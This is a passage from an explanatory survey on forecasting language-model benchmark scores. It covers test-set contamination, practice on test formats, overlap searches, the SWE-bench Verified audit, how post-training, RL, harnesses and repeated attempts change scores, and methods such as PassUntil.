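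A third set of experiments tested models on questions whose answers they must write out in full. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test to the training data of models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies, at 20 tokens per parameter. The models solved almost none of the problems with 10 copies or fewer, but their scores jumped close to the maximum at around 100 copies.

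The MATH test has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies is a very large amount, making up 2% of the largest model's training text and about 20% of the smallest model's. For any given number of copies, larger models' loss on the test solutions still fell by a greater proportion.

Schaeffer and colleagues then fitted a scaling law to the loss on the test solutions. They estimated that, without contamination, the loss could not fall below 3.594 nats, however much compute was used. Almost all the contaminated models had a lower loss, even those trained with a single copy of the test. The researchers conclude that, under the usual assumptions, one copy can reduce the loss more than infinite compute could without contamination. This conclusion depends on the estimated limit, which they derived from only five very small models. A loss of 3.594 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 36 equally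 likely tokens, and some models could probably do better than that on mathematical solutions.

The studies' findings on model size differ most when training continues on fresh text. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times the usual number of tokens. The extra text raised the loss on the test only if the data contained more than about 32 copies of the test for the 34-million-parameter models, or about one copy for the 93-million-parameter models. They conclude that larger models lose the benefit of contamination more readily, whereas the OLMo experiments found that models of different sizes forgot equally once the amount of new text was in proportion to their size.

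The lower threshold may partly reflect how much the models had gained. A small model that learned little from a few copies has less to forget than a larger model that learned more from them, so for the small model the general benefit of extra text outweighs the loss. Larger models could therefore still have a greater advantage at the end of training.

The evidence suggests that recall of test questions rises with model size until it levels off, if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, as in most scaling-law fits. If the small runs use many more tokens per parameter than the large run, recall will rise more steeply. If the large run uses more tokens per parameter than the small runs, forgetting could cancel the rise. None of the controlled pretraining runs used models larger than 8 billion parameters, so these patterns may change in much larger models.

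### Practice on the test task

A newer model can also score higher because its training data contained more material resembling the test, even if no test questions leaked into it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding instructions or question-and-answer text to pretraining data. Some developers also chose their data mixtures based on benchmark scores.

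They separated the effect of a model's generation from that of its compute by fitting

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the chance level, C is pretraining compute and c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each benchmark and tested it again. The material for MMLU was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and the material for GSM8K was about 600,000 mathematics problems.

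| Benchmark | Advantage of newer models before practice | Advantage after practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

After the adjustment, the remaining differences between older and newer models were not statistically significant. The older models improved much more, which suggests that the newer ones had already had the kind of practice the adjustment provided. Before the adjustment, Pythia models scored no better than chance on MMLU, and Qwen 1.5 models looked far better. Afterwards, both followed much the same curve.

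Equal scores after fine-tuning do not rule out leaks, because fine-tuning can make a model forget memorised answers. In the MATH experiments, fine-tuning on the benchmark's separate training problems raised the loss on the test set when pretraining had included more than 10 copies of the test set. A better check is to change the format of the questions. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored the full text of MMLU answers instead of the option letters, the newer models' advantage almost disappeared. If these models had memorised MMLU answers, they should have kept an advantage in this format too.

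On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when scored on full answers, but they led by 12 and 11 points when the researchers made the opposite change, turning the questions into multiple choice with letters. Most of the newer models' advantage on MMLU therefore seems to have come from practice with the format. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, which the researchers could not rescore this way.

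Fine-tuning also lowered the compute at which accuracy began to climb. Using only the older models, the researchers estimated that MMLU scores started to rise at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. After the models were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, the estimate fell to 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about a twentieth as much. A straight line in log compute then accounted for 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. An apparent jump at large scale can therefore arise partly because small models haven't been trained for the test, and fine-tuning small models may help to forecast the jump.

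Practice and leaked questions need different remedies. Replacing the questions removes the benefit of memorised answers, but a model that has learned the format through practice will still benefit from it on new questions. Giving every model the same practice makes them equally familiar with the task but doesn't remove leaked answers from the training data. In the worked example, practice would raise the clean accuracy. Adding practice material only to the large run would bias a forecast, like any other change in the training mixture between runs.

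### Searching for overlap

Developers who have the training data can search it for the test questions, usually by looking for n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) that appear in both. They then compare the score on the whole benchmark with the score on questions that have little or no overlap with the training data.

In the worked example, the large model scores 66.4% on all questions and 60% on the clean ones, so a perfect search for leaked questions would reveal the full 6.4 points of inflation. If the search missed half of the leaked questions, they would stay in the supposedly clean set. The model would then score 63.6% on that set, and the estimated inflation would be only 2.8 points. A developer could correct the forecast by extrapolating clean scores, but only if the search worked equally well on the training data for every run.

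Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared four methods of finding test questions in training data, using 13 benchmarks, four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models. The best method overall measured the fraction of a question covered by its longest run of tokens matching the training data. Adding up all the matches worked less well because common phrases from unrelated documents can make an unseen question look contaminated. Searches that required runs longer than 8 tokens, or ignored runs that occurred only once in the corpus, missed leaks that affected scores.

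Contamination raised the scores of the largest Llama model, with 65 billion parameters, by an estimated 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard. Estimates for the Pythia models were mostly between 2 and 8 points. Larger models generally gained more from the same amount of overlap when their scores still had room to improve, which agrees with the controlled experiments.

The largest of these estimates may be too high. Singh and colleagues chose the threshold for each model and benchmark that gave the most statistically significant difference, which tends to favour large differences. On BIG-Bench Hard, the chosen threshold for Llama 65B was only 5% of a question's tokens. The benchmark combines tasks with very different wording, so this threshold could separate easy tasks from hard ones instead of seen questions from unseen ones. Overlap also does not always affect scores. On SIQA and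 on COPA, a test of everyday reasoning, the search flagged up to about half of the questions but found no significant effect.

Recent model reports still use similar searches. *HRM-Text* (2026) looked for matching runs of 13 and 20 tokens and found no significant contamination in its 0.6-billion-parameter model. Its 1-billion-parameter model may have benefited slightly from contamination on DROP, a reading test, but it still scored 81.1 on the 5,904 questions with no detected overlap. Because these runs are long, the search may have missed some leaks.

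A smaller training set allows a more thorough check. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This can catch paraphrases that an n-gram search would miss. But the check leaves out the reference answers, so it would not find an answer that leaked without its question.

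### Fresh, rewritten and private questions

Outsiders who can't search the training data, as is usually the case, can test a model on different questions. In the MATH experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues reworded some problems and changed the numbers in others. Scores fell to nearly zero at every model size and contamination level, so the models had memorised particular texts. But the uncontaminated models also scored almost zero, so the experiment could not show how memory and real skill combine in a capable model.

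Sampling varied answers from a model can also expose memorisation. Suppose a model gives each token of a memorised solution a probability of 0.99. It reproduces the whole solution if it always picks the most probable token, but if it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it reproduces a 400-token solution only 1.8% of the time. In the MATH experiments, random sampling cut scores by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models, but by only about half in the others. A model with real skill can still reach the answer by another route, so a large drop suggests memorisation.

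Fresh questions avoid these problems if the developer writes them after collecting the training data. *LatestEval* (2023) builds reading tests from recently published text for this reason. But new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a score on a new test does not extend a curve fitted to an old one. A forecaster must give the small models the same new questions. Once the questions are public, they can enter the next training corpus.

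Private test sets stay out of training data for longer than public ones, but they can still leak information. A developer who repeatedly tests versions of a model on the same private questions, and keeps whichever version scores best, gradually fits the model to those questions. BAITBENCH lists this as a separate way for information from a test to reach a model.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

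A current example is SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark with 500 problems from 12 public Python projects and hidden tests that check each fix. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised others to do the same.

Part of the problem was faulty grading. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required details that the problem description did not mention, such as the exact name of a function. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that was missing from the problem description and that the project had added in a later version.

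To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the correct fix for each bug and 15 turns to test whether the other model could reproduce it. A separate model then checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some fixes or problem descriptions. Gemini, for example, supplied the corrected line of code when given only a task's identification number.

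This is strong evidence that all three models had seen at least some of the problems or fixes in training. But OpenAI did not report what share of the 500 problems each model could recall, or how many points this added to its score. Recalling a fix after persistent questioning also doesn't show that the model would use it during a normal test. A model might also learn of a fix from the project's own code or release notes without seeing the benchmark. That is still a leaked answer, but it is harder to remove because developers have good reasons to train on public code.

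The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so leaked knowledge could account for up to about 6 points of GPT-5.2's score on those tasks alone. Some of the solutions may have been good guesses, and leaks may also have helped on other problems. The best published score had risen by a similar amount, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the previous six months. OpenAI says such gains increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, but the audit did not compare successive models, so it cannot show how much of the rise came from leaks.

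Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same questioning revealed fewer and milder leaks there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

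## How post-training and inference methods change the score being predicted

The SWE-bench Verified scores came from finished products, whereas developers fit most scaling laws to base models. A finished product's score also depends on post-training and on choices about how to run the model on the test, and a forecast from pretraining compute does not specify either.

Post-training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When testing the finished model, the developer decides how long it may reason, how many attempts it gets, which tools it can use and which harness runs the test. The harness is the program that passes each task to the model, records earlier steps and carries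 out the model's actions.

The published score therefore depends on at least three things:

score = F(C, P, I)

A scaling law for base models describes how the benchmark score changes with pretraining compute when there is no post-training and the model is always run the same way at inference. Suppose such a law correctly predicts that a base model will solve 40% of a benchmark. If post-training could add 10 to 30 points and longer reasoning another 5 to 20, the published score could be from 55% to 90%.

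Developers also change P from one generation of models to the next. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) notes that DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute for R1-Zero's RL as for its pretraining, and that RL compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3. Someone who plotted published scores against pretraining compute would attribute gains from RL to pretraining.

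The number of points post-training adds depends on the base model, and the number extra attempts add depends on both the base model and its post-training. A developer therefore can't forecast the stages separately and add up the results.

### More pretraining and a lower final score

Post-training can reverse the order of two base models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B and fine-tuned each on the same instruction-following data, using the best learning rate for each checkpoint. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always meant better scores. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the 2.3 trillion one on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on ARC. Overall, it fell to the level of models with half as much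 pretraining.

Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. They trained small models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its loss. The loss after adding noise fell at first, because the base model improved faster than its fragility grew, and rose later, when fragility grew faster than the base model improved. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

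A simplified network with two linear layers shows why this can happen. It learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. If the network has d inputs and the noise added to each weight has variance γ², learning a feature of strength σ changes the expected loss after noise by about

2dγ²σ − σ²

The first term is the extra damage that noise can do once the network relies on the feature, and the second is the error that the feature removes. Features stronger than 2dγ² are worth learning, but weaker ones, which the network learns last, make the noisy network worse.

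The OLMo comparison is confounded because all the checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later checkpoint had also trained at a lower rate. Springer and colleagues removed this difference in the small-model experiments, and some tasks still got worse with long pretraining even when they tuned the fine-tuning learning rate. They saw no decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the decline at 1 billion parameters began at about 2,500. If the effect depends on this ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would need over 17 trillion tokens to show it. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, which is fairly close.

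A 2 or 3% drop in score is small, but one checkpoint used only 1.3 times as much compute as the other. A forecaster extrapolating from the base models' scores would have predicted a gain.

### What predicts the score after RL

Developers often choose the fine-tuned model with the best score as the starting point for RL. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and averaging their scores over seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of Llama 3 8B models, the score after fine-tuning accounted for 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Predicting the score after RL from the fine-tuned score therefore gives a typical error only about a quarter smaller than always guessing the average would.

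Some fine-tuning choices pushed the scores before and after RL in opposite directions. Fine-tuning Mistral NeMo 12B for more epochs (passes through the same data) kept raising its score for up to four epochs, but the score after RL stopped improving after two. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's score well above the base model's, but more epochs lowered the score after RL. Training only on short example solutions raised scores quickly, but the gains did not last through RL.

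Two models with the same score can differ in how much they can gain from RL. For example, two models might each get 30% of their answers right on a set of 100 problems, but model A always solves the same 30 problems and no others, while model B solves every problem 30% of the time. GRPO, the RL method Kang and colleagues used, compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. Model A can't learn from this because its answers to any one problem are all right or all wrong. Model B can, because it produces both right and wrong answers to almost every problem. Giving each model 16 attempts per problem would show the difference, since A would still solve only 30 problems and B would solve almost all 100.

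Kang and colleagues therefore propose two other predictors. One is pass@k (the fraction of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts) with a large k. The other is the loss on reasoning examples held out from fine-tuning, which rises when a model has begun to memorise the fine-tuning examples. Using these measures instead of the fine-tuned score raised R² by up to 0.5.

Pretraining loss can also predict the result of RL if the developer keeps the later stages fixed. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them on puzzles with RL, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, models with lower pretraining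 loss reached higher scores at a given amount of RL compute.

Models with more pretraining tokens also learned faster during RL, which widens the gap between models. If one model gains 6 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute and another gains 9, a 5-point lead for the faster learner becomes 11 points after a hundredfold increase. The best split of compute between pretraining and RL also changed with the size of the budget. For a 20-million-parameter model, RL's share in the best-performing splits rose from 5% to 32% of total compute as the budget grew. A developer who divides compute well will therefore change the post-training as pretraining grows, so a forecast cannot treat P as constant.

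Chess is much narrower than language, but a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics text showed the same pattern between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. That is at most 200 tokens per parameter, far below the level at which OLMo-1B began to degrade, so this result is consistent with the one from Springer and colleagues. The results from Kang and colleagues are also consistent, because they varied the fine-tuning while Shen and colleagues held it fixed.

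Loss on general text is a poor guide to task performance when models differ in nearly every respect. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) used this loss to rank 18 reasoning models from six families on six difficult benchmarks. The average rank correlation with the true order was only 0.36. The models differed in their pretraining data, which alone can make loss a poor predictor of scores, so this result does not show how much post-training contributed to the low correlation.

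Whether RL improves or worsens performance on a task can depend on the starting model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. The Gemma model had already been post-trained and the Qwen model had not, so the cause may be that earlier training rather than the model family. Either way, a developer can't measure the effect of an RL recipe on one model and add it to the forecast for another.

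### Extrapolating an RL run

Within a single RL recipe, progress can be quite regular. Khatri and colleagues describe it with a curve that rises towards a ceiling:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is RL compute instead of pretraining compute, and R is the fraction of answers the model gets right. R₀ is the starting value of R, A is its ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which R is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply R rises.

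In the study's longest run, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained for 100,000 GPU-hours and tested on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the RL data. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, compared with 0.655 for a curve fitted to the whole run. Three smaller runs of the same recipe varied by about 0.015, so the study treats differences below 0.02 as noise. For a larger model, it fitted a curve to the first 16,000 hours and extrapolated it to 45,000.

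These forecasts are good, but they cover short distances, with extrapolation gaps of 2 and 2.8 compared with 300 for the Delphi loss forecast. Doubling the compute late in a run may also change the score very little. For example, if the 8-billion-parameter model had started at 0.30 and reached its midpoint at 10,000 hours (made-up values), its score would have risen by only 1.4 points between 50,000 and 100,000 hours.

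The choice of curve affected the prediction more than the amount of data did. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same first half of the long run, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually answer every problem correctly.

Fits to the early part of a run have a problem that also affects curves with a transition. The next table shows two made-up runs that start at 30% with B = 1.5.

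| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Ceiling 60%, midpoint 10,000 | Ceiling 90%, midpoint 15,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 100,000 | 59% | 86% |

A developer who stopped at 1,000 hours could not tell which run they had. Shen and colleagues had this problem in their chess experiments, where most runs ended before levelling off, so they instead fitted a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute. The line describes how the score rises but cannot predict where it will level off.

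The ceiling also depends on technical details that a forecaster would rarely know. In one recipe, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, which a smooth curve fitted to the earlier hours would not have predicted.

Their formula applies to one base model and one set of training problems. It does not account for pretraining compute, which they leave to future work. They tested it mainly on problems like those in the RL data, so it does not directly predict scores on public benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues fitted similar curves, which were more reliable for some training mixtures and kinds of task than for others.

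### Fine-tuning small models to anticipate a jump

Fine-tuning can also help to forecast scores that are still at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, noticed that a fine-tuned model starts to succeed at a task at a higher pretraining loss than a model that only sees a few worked examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning data moves this starting point further towards weaker models, much as practice on test-like tasks did for the older models on MMLU. They describe accuracy with a flat line that turns upwards at a loss of E:

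accuracy = b + a × max(E − L, 0)

L is the pretraining loss, b is the starting accuracy and a is the slope. The turning point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" fits all the constants in its formula together, then sets D, the number of fine-tuning examples, to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose accuracy starts to rise at a loss of 1.90 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at 1.85 with 1,000 and at 1.80 with 100. Continuing the trend to five examples gives 1.735. A developer whose best model has only reached a loss of 1.78 could then predict that an ability the model doesn't yet show will start to appear at about 1.735.

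Snell and colleagues fitted this formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and used the 7-billion and 13-billion versions to check the predictions. On MMLU, they could predict the turning point from models with 4.3 times less compute. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (a test of judging grammar) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

A prediction counted as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true turning point. That margin is generous, because in the worked example of the scaling law, lowering the loss by 0.1 from 2.13 takes nearly nine times the compute. If OpenLLaMA follows a similar curve, a prediction could pass the test and still be wrong by more than the lead it gives the developer. Many predictions were much closer than 0.1, but the quoted leads are still best read as rough estimates.

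Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. Each of the three sizes of Llama 2 solved less than 0.2% of them. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast because no Llama 2 model that large exists.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding score across a thousandfold gap in compute, but only on problems that its small models could sometimes solve. Snell and colleagues address the harder case in which the small models show no ability on the task, and they acknowledge that their forecasts, which reach only four times further in compute, fall far short of what high-stakes decisions need. Their forecast is for a base model with a few examples in its prompt. A model that will be fine-tuned reaches its turning point earlier, at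 the value of E for the planned amount of fine-tuning data D.

### Longer prompts and repeated attempts

Some inference conditions have scaling laws of their own. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, combine training compute with the length of the prompt:

score = [1 − exp(−A(C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B(n/n₀)^β)] × σ(n_max − n)

C is training compute and n is the number of tokens in the prompt. The constants are fitted to the data, except for n_max, the longest prompt the model can handle. The function σ is close to 1 when the prompt is within that limit and close to 0 when it is longer. (The paper prints the difference the other way round, probably by mistake, since that would penalise prompts within the limit.) Because the formula multiplies the terms, a longer prompt helps little if the model is too weak to use it.

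They fitted the law to 12 versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, giving each up to 511 worked examples before the question. The average error was 1.0 point on arithmetic, 3.7 on common-sense questions and 0.7 on translation. These small errors are mostly evidence for the part of the formula about prompt length, because the 12 models had practically only two levels of training compute, and many different curves can pass through two points.

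Predictions for other models are a better test of the compute term. For Llama 2 70B, with over five times the compute of the largest model in the fit, the errors on the three tasks averaged 1.9 points. For four models from the Gemma and Qwen families, the errors averaged 6.8 points, and the forecast for Gemma-2-2B on common-sense questions was 26 points too low. Like most of the other laws, this one therefore works best within one model family.

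The number of attempts can matter as much as the model. Krajewski and colleagues extended their law from pretraining compute to accuracy so that it also covers pass@k on HumanEval. If Q is the pass@k score, their formula is equivalent to

−ln Q = A × C^α × k^(β + δ ln C)

The exponents α and β are negative, so more compute and more attempts both raise Q. The constant δ lets the benefit of extra attempts change with compute, and the researchers found that better-trained models gained more from extra attempts. They fitted the law to runs below 6 × 10^21 FLOP with at most 32 attempts, then predicted the remaining results with a mean absolute error of 2.8 points.

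The next table uses made-up constants to show how the formula works.

| Attempts | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 45% | 69% |
| 100 | 67% | 86% |

The smaller model with 10 attempts beats the larger model with one. A forecast of a HumanEval score therefore means little unless it specifies the number of attempts. In practice, extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify the right answer. Programming problems often come with tests that can do this, but many other tasks do not.

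Krajewski and colleagues fitted this law to base models, but RL can change the relation it describes. In most of the comparisons by Cheng and colleagues, especially in mathematics, RL raised the score for one attempt but lowered it for 1,024 attempts. Their Qwen model used an average of 2.66 approaches per question after RL, down from 3.24.

RL can raise a model's score with one attempt per problem but lower its score with many attempts. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. A base model that solves one problem 50% of the time and the other 1% of the time scores 25.5% on average with one attempt and almost 100% with 1,024. If RL raises the first rate to 95% but makes the model abandon the unusual approach that sometimes solved the second problem, the average score rises to 47.5% with one attempt but falls to 50% with 1,024. A law fitted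 to the base model would therefore overestimate how much extra attempts help after RL.

RL does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the base Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. On another benchmark, CodeContests, adding 5,000 coding problems to the RL data reversed the change in the score for 1,024 attempts. Forecasting the score for many attempts therefore requires measuring it on the same task after RL.

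### One model on two harnesses

The harness alone can change a model's score substantially. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for the same model on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which treats all providers alike, and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to control which parts of a long session the model can still see.

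Pretraining compute was identical in the two tests, so a forecast based on it would have given the same score for both. A prediction of 65% would have been 2 points off on one harness and 35 points off on the other. None of the laws above has a term for the harness. Montgomery and colleagues' formula includes the length of the prompt but not how well a program chooses the prompt's contents.

Two scores from one model also can't show how the benefit of the better harness changes with scale. A weaker model might gain little from it because it fails for other reasons, and a stronger one might not need it. Adding 37 points to the next model's Standard score would not reliably predict its score with the better harness.

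To make a forecast that anyone could check, the forecaster would have had to specify at least the following conditions.

| Condition | What to specify |
|---|---|
| Model | The version, including its post-training |
| Reasoning | The limit on tokens, time or cost per environment |
| Attempts | How many the model gets, and which of them count |
| Harness | Standard or Provider Adapter, with any tools and memory |
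| Test | Which set of environments, and how the score combines them |

An outsider had a better chance of forecasting the Standard score, because the foundation tests models from different companies on that harness. Forecasting the other score also meant guessing which features OpenAI would build and how well they would suit this test.

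## Proposals that change what is measured

Several research groups have tried to make task scores easier to forecast by measuring something else on small models. The simplest substitute is the log probability of the correct answer. It rises steadily with compute on most questions because it leaves out the wrong options, but a developer who has predicted it must still convert it into accuracy, which requires first measuring both on real models. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that a loss of 1.0 on the correct answers does not by itself imply any particular accuracy.

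When a model writes its own answer, the log probability of a single token sequence also understates the chance that the answer is right, because even one wording can be split into tokens in several ways. In GPT-4's vocabulary, for example, the text "123" can be one, two or three tokens.

### Forecasting every option

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test also depends on the wrong options, so Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting those too. For each question, the forecaster would fit a curve to each option, extend the curves to the large model's compute, and check which curve is highest there. The predicted accuracy is the fraction of questions where that is the correct option's curve. On MMLU, this takes about 56,000 curves.

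The evidence that such curves exist is encouraging but limited. On several benchmarks, the probabilities of right and wrong options rise together as compute grows, so there may be a trend to fit for each option. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varies by many orders of magnitude, so the correct option's curve can't replace theirs.

The curves would also have to be accurate. Suppose the log probability of the correct option is 0.4 below that of the strongest wrong option, and the gap shrinks by 0.6 with each tenfold increase in compute. The model should start to get the question right after a 4.6-fold increase. If each option's slope has an independent error of 0.2, the rate at which the gap shrinks has an error of about 0.28, and the model could easily start to get the question right anywhere between a 3-fold and an 18-fold increase.

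Such errors don't necessarily cancel when the forecaster adds up the predictions for individual questions. If the large model answers 90% of the questions correctly and the forecast is wrong about a random 10% of them, the predicted accuracy is 82%, because there are far more right answers to misjudge than wrong ones. A forecaster could reduce this bias by predicting the probability that the model answers each question correctly, but would need a good estimate of the errors.

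Schaeffer and colleagues left the fitting to future work and did not test any forecasts on larger models. No later work seems to have tested option-by-option forecasts. The closest attempt may be *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), which models wrong answers to explain majority voting, where a model answers a question many times and submits its most common answer. With enough attempts, the submitted answer is correct if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. The paper assumes that each wrong answer, ranked from most to least common, is less common than the one before by a constant factor, and fits that factor to the observed voting results.

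For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each wrong answer is half as common as the one before, the leading wrong answer comes up about 30% of the time and the vote is right. If each is only a fifth as common as the one before, the leading wrong answer comes up 48% of the time and the vote is wrong. The fits suggest that larger models' errors may be more concentrated on particular wrong answers. If so, a forecaster can't assume that the relative frequencies of wrong answers stay the same as models grow. But the paper fits this pattern to models already tested, and does not predict which wrong answer a larger model will give most often.

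### Sampling until the model succeeds

Giving small models many attempts at a task can reveal progress while their ordinary scores are still zero. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 98% chance of failing its first 20. In 10,000 attempts, it should succeed about ten times, with a standard error of about three.

PassUntil, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, adjusts the number of attempts to the problem. (They are a different team from Hu, Pan and colleagues, who proposed a neural network for forecasting scores.) The model answers at random according to its probabilities, and a checker grades each answer before the model tries again. Sampling stops after r successes, where r is 1 or 2, or at a limit of 10,000 or 100,000 attempts. If it took K attempts, the score is

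PU = r / K

Easy problems stop early, so most of the computation goes to the hard ones.

The stopping rule biases scores upward. If the true rate is 0.1%, the model still has about a 10% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, and each such early success gives a score of at least 1%. With r = 1, the average score over many such problems is 0.7%, seven times the true rate. With r = 2, it is about twice the true rate. When r is 1, the factor grows as successes get rarer, so the bias inflates the smallest models' scores the most and flattens the curve. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes the bias if r is at least 2 and sampling does not hit the limit.

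To extrapolate the score, Hu and colleagues assume that the loss on every token of the answer falls towards zero along a power law with the same exponent. Multiplying the token probabilities then gives

PU = exp(−c × N^(−α))

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are fitted constants. Plotting ln(−ln PU) against ln N should give a straight line. OpenAI used nearly the same formula for GPT-4's coding score.

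In one study, researchers trained two series of models on 20 tokens per parameter, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and other text. For each series, they fitted curves to the results of six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, then used the curves to predict the performance of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. The table compares predictions from a single curve for the whole test with predictions from a separate curve for each problem. Emoji Movie tests whether a model can name the film that a row of emojis describes, and Date Understanding tests whether it can do calculations with dates.

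| Test | Training text | Measured | Forecast, one curve | Forecast, curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval | Mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | Mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | Mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Fitting a separate curve to each problem helped on three of the four because performance on different problems improves at different scales. On one HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% with the smallest model to 80% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the largest model used in the fit reached 0.8%. For problems with too few successes to fit a curve, Hu and colleagues predicted the loss on the reference answer and converted it into a success rate, using the relation between the two that they had found on easier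 problems.

The paper's best-known result, the 0.05% error in the first row, is a relative error on a single score, and the Emoji Movie forecast was 19% too high. The target model used only about 2.5 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. These are good forecasts of very low scores, which an ordinary test would barely detect, but they don't show that the method works over the hundredfold gaps in compute that developers care about.

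PassUntil works only if right answers can be recognised automatically and guessing almost never succeeds. Multiple-choice tests are unsuitable because lucky guesses would hide the small gains the method is meant to detect. Even on Emoji Movie, Hu and colleagues had to remove 9 of the 50 questions because the film titles were common words that a model could produce by accident. The forecast also applies only to answers sampled at random, whereas many published scores come from the model's most probable answer. The method can also require a lot of computation, since 10,000 attempts at each HumanEval problem means generating 1.6 million programs per model.

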